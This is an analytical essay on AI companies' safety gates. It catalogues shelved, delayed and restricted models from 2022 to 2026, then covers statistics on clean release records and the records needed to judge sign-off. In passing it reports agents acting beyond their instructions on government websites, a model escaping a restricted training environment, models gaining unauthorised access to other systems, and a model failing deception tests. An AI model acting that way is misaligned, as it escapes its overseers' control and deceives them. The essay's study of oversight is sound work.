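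A developer can shelve a version and still keep the model. OpenAI said it would use the same base model for future versions of GPT-6 while it worked on the faults. Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* that GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November.

### The September training halt

Days before it shelved GPT-6.1, OpenAI halted training of its latest models for the second time in three months. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that the announcement came hours after the company disclosed that its agents had acted beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. But OpenAI's incident report linked the halt to a different incident, a model's escape from a restricted training environment on 20 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

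Anyone counting safety decisions from news reports could therefore record the right outcome but the wrong cause. The cause matters when judging a gate, because a halt that follows a company's own monitoring is better evidence that internal controls work than one that follows public embarrassment.

### Anthropic's restrictions and delay

Anthropic has more often limited access to a model than cancelled it. In June 2026 it released a safer version of Mythos, its most capable model for cyberattacks. Dianne Penn, an Anthropic product executive, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with that release. Anthropic, like OpenAI, has also released some models to selected partners first.

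A limited release gives reviewers an option between approving and blocking a model, but it also makes the record harder to interpret. A company may limit access for reasons other than safety, such as a shortage of computing power.

In August, OpenAI paused some of its work, while Anthropic said that the safeguards in its 186-page risk report made a pause unnecessary for its most capable models. Both had recently reported models gaining unauthorised access to other systems during tests, though Anthropic had accidentally given its models internet access. Outsiders can't tell from the companies' decisions alone whether Anthropic had better safeguards or OpenAI was more cautious.

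Anthropic did slow down later. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that it had delayed its next model's pretraining (the first and longest stage of training) by at least six weeks, to January. Amodei said the delay would give the company time to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted it. Anthropic also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

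As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable AI. A fixed wait has an advantage over a reviewer's right to ask for time because nobody has to be persuaded to grant it. Its value depends on whether someone tests the model during those two weeks and can extend the wait if the results are bad.

### Other developers

Google and Meta have withheld models too, though their clearest cases are old. In 2022, Google's researchers decided not to release a public demo of Imagen, which generates images from text, or its code, partly because of possible misuse. Meta made a similar decision in 2023 about Voicebox, which could imitate a voice from a short recording. Both were research projects rather than finished products with a launch date, so withholding them probably meant giving up much less than shelving GPT-6.1 did.

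Testers at Microsoft raised the warning about xAI's Grok 4, and the company limited access to the model on its own cloud service. In China, the authorities publish lists of registered generative AI services. A service they rejected would be missing from these lists, as would one its developer had quietly withdrawn.

In an older case, from July 2025, Altman postponed an OpenAI model whose weights the company planned to publish, saying that it needed more safety tests. PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* (2025) reports that this was the second delay. OECD's *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2025) records Altman's point that nobody can take weights back after publication. The company published the weights in August.

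### The cases together

The table includes stops, delays, restrictions and releases that went ahead despite a warning or without the required review.

| Date and model | What happened | What prompted the concern or dispute | Who announced, confirmed or explained it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022: Google's Imagen | Google withheld the code and a public demonstration | Possible misuse and other social harms | Google's researchers |
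| Late 2022: GPT-4 in Bing | Microsoft tested it in India before the joint safety board's review | A missed review | Microsoft, after first denying it |
| 2023: Meta's Voicebox | Meta withheld the model and code | Possible misuse | Meta |
| April 2025: GPT-4o update | OpenAI released it, then began withdrawing it three days later | Some expert testers felt it was slightly off | OpenAI |
| July 2025: OpenAI's open-weight model | OpenAI delayed it, then published it in August | A need for more safety tests | Altman |
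| August 2025: xAI's Grok 4 | Microsoft offered it only to selected customers | Microsoft's testers | The Verge reported it |
| June 2026: Anthropic's Mythos | Anthropic released a safer version | Its ability to carry out cyberattacks | Penn |
| June 2026: Anthropic's Fable 5 | The US government suspended access, then lifted the restrictions | Another company's jailbreak | The US government |
| July and August 2026: OpenAI's training | OpenAI paused some of it for two weeks | The Hugging Face break-in | OpenAI |
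| August 2026: GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI delayed it, added safeguards and released it in September | Internal tests and expert assessments | OpenAI |
| September 2026: OpenAI's training | OpenAI halted it until 1 October | A model's escape from a restricted environment | OpenAI |
| September 2026: GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI shelved it | Poor results in alignment tests | Jain, after a newspaper report |
| November 2026: Anthropic's next model | Anthropic delayed pretraining by at least six weeks | A wish to improve security and alignment | Amodei |

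Some of these decisions concerned training, and the governments and companies involved had different powers, so dividing the number of stops by 13 would not give a meaningful success rate.

### Stops and failures that stay hidden

OpenAI and Anthropic appear most often in the table, but that may be because they publish more about their decisions. A company that never announces a delay could have reviewers who stop bad models early, or no effective reviewers.

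Companies have reasons to announce some stops and hide others. Publicising a delay can make a company look responsible when politicians are considering new laws, but it can also worry investors. Jackson saw signs that investors were reacting badly to talk of unsafe models. Both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, so it is hard to predict which motive would be stronger. OpenAI announced Astra's delay itself but confirmed the GPT-6.1 decision after a newspaper had reported it.

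Bad approvals are even harder to count, because people usually learn about one only when someone traces visible harm back to the model.

Suppose a company's reviewers examine 20 unsafe models over several years. They stop 12, and the company announces nine of those stops. The company releases the other eight, and two of them cause harm that people trace to the model. The public sees nine successes and two failures, so the reviewers seem to stop 82% of unsafe models when they actually stop 60%. If the company had announced only one stop, the same reviewers would seem to stop 33%.

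### The rule of three

A long run of releases without a known disaster may look reassuring. Statisticians have a simple way to work out how much it proves. If each release has the same chance p of a serious failure, and failures are independent, the chance of seeing none in n releases is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 30 releases, that chance falls to 5% when:

(1 − p)³⁰ = 0.05

If a company has had no failures in 30 releases, a failure rate of up to 9.5% is still compatible with that record at 95% confidence. The rule of three approximates this limit by dividing three by the number of releases, which gives 10%. To bring the limit down to 1%, the company would need about 300 releases without a failure. At 12 releases a year, that would take 25 years, and its models and staff would change completely in that time.

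This calculation favors the companies because it assumes that every failure becomes known and that each release is an independent test. If only a quarter of failures become known, a clean record of 30 releases is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 38%. Successive models also often share a base model, safeguards and reviewers. If 30 releases were only as informative as ten independent ones, the upper limit would be 26% even if every failure became known.

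The GPT-4o update counts as a failure if the question is about bad approvals, but not if it is about the kind of catastrophe that frontier safety policies mainly address. Counting it gives one failure in 30, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 15%.

Most importantly, approving a safe model doesn't show whether a gate would stop an unsafe one. If only three of the 30 models had been unsafe and the reviewers had stopped all three, the upper limit on the share of unsafe models they miss would be 63%. Early models had limited abilities, so an approver could have signed without reading anything and still had a perfect record. Such a record is weak evidence of how well the same person would judge a much more capable model.

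### Two readings of the GPT-6.1 decision

The GPT-6.1 case is probably the best single piece of evidence that internal sign-off can work. Testers measured a problem, and the company gave up a planned launch because of it, at an awkward time and apparently without a government order. A process that existed only for appearances would probably not have produced that result. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, had welcomed the August pause as a possible guide for handling later safety concerns.

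Jackson agrees that OpenAI seems to have made the right decision in September 2026 but thinks it shouldn't have been OpenAI's to make. Companies gain a lot from having the best model on the market, and a competitor in the same position might have gone ahead. It's unclear who at OpenAI made the decision, but the company's own framework would have let that one person go ahead too.

Outside circumstances may have helped. OpenAI had just halted training, members of Congress were pressing AI companies to slow down, and journalists were reporting a series of incidents. Andrew Freedman, who co-founded the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued in August that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left if there had been no pause. If so, the possibility of losing staff worked as an informal check on the leadership. That check would protect the public less if researchers were less worried or jobs were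 harder to find.

A single good decision does little to distinguish these explanations, because both make it likely. Suppose a company with binding rules would shelve a model like GPT-6.1 95% of the time, and one that relied on its leaders' resolve would do so 70% of the time. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely would put the chance of binding rules at 58% after seeing one such model shelved, and at 82% after seeing five shelved in a row. The 82% figure holds only if those five were all the models that deserved to be stopped, and it would be wrong if the company had quietly released a sixth.

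### Records that could settle the question

Suppose reviewers at an AI company object to eight models in a year, and its leaders hold back two and release six. The public hears about the two and may admire the company's caution, though three-quarters of the objections failed. To find that out, someone would need records of:

- every objection to a release or to internal use, including those that the objector later dropped;
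- every override, with the name of the person responsible and the reasons they gave at the time;
- near misses, such as a dangerous fault that an engineer happened to find after the approvals but before the launch;
- the reasons for approvals as well as stops, and any pass marks that the company set before testing.

For GPT-6.1, the date when OpenAI set its pass mark for deception would be especially useful. If OpenAI had set it months earlier and blocked every model that failed, that would strongly support the view that its process works. If it had released two earlier models with similar results, the September decision would look more like a response to that month's pressures. The record should also include whether the SAG recommended shelving the model and whether any leaders disagreed.

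Near misses would provide evidence much faster than disasters. Since 1976, US pilots have been able to report near misses confidentially to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots. An AI company could let testers report to a similar outside body. If reviewers caught 20 serious faults in a year and people found another ten only by luck, the company would have good reason to improve its release review, even if none of the 30 had harmed anyone.

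A company could leave awkward cases out of its own records, so an independent auditor would have to check that the records were complete. The auditor could compare the list of approvals with the servers' records of when each model became available, then privately ask a random sample of testers whether their objections were on file. Even without the technical details, the public would learn more about the sign-off process from a yearly count of objections, stops and overrides than from another announcement of a delayed model.
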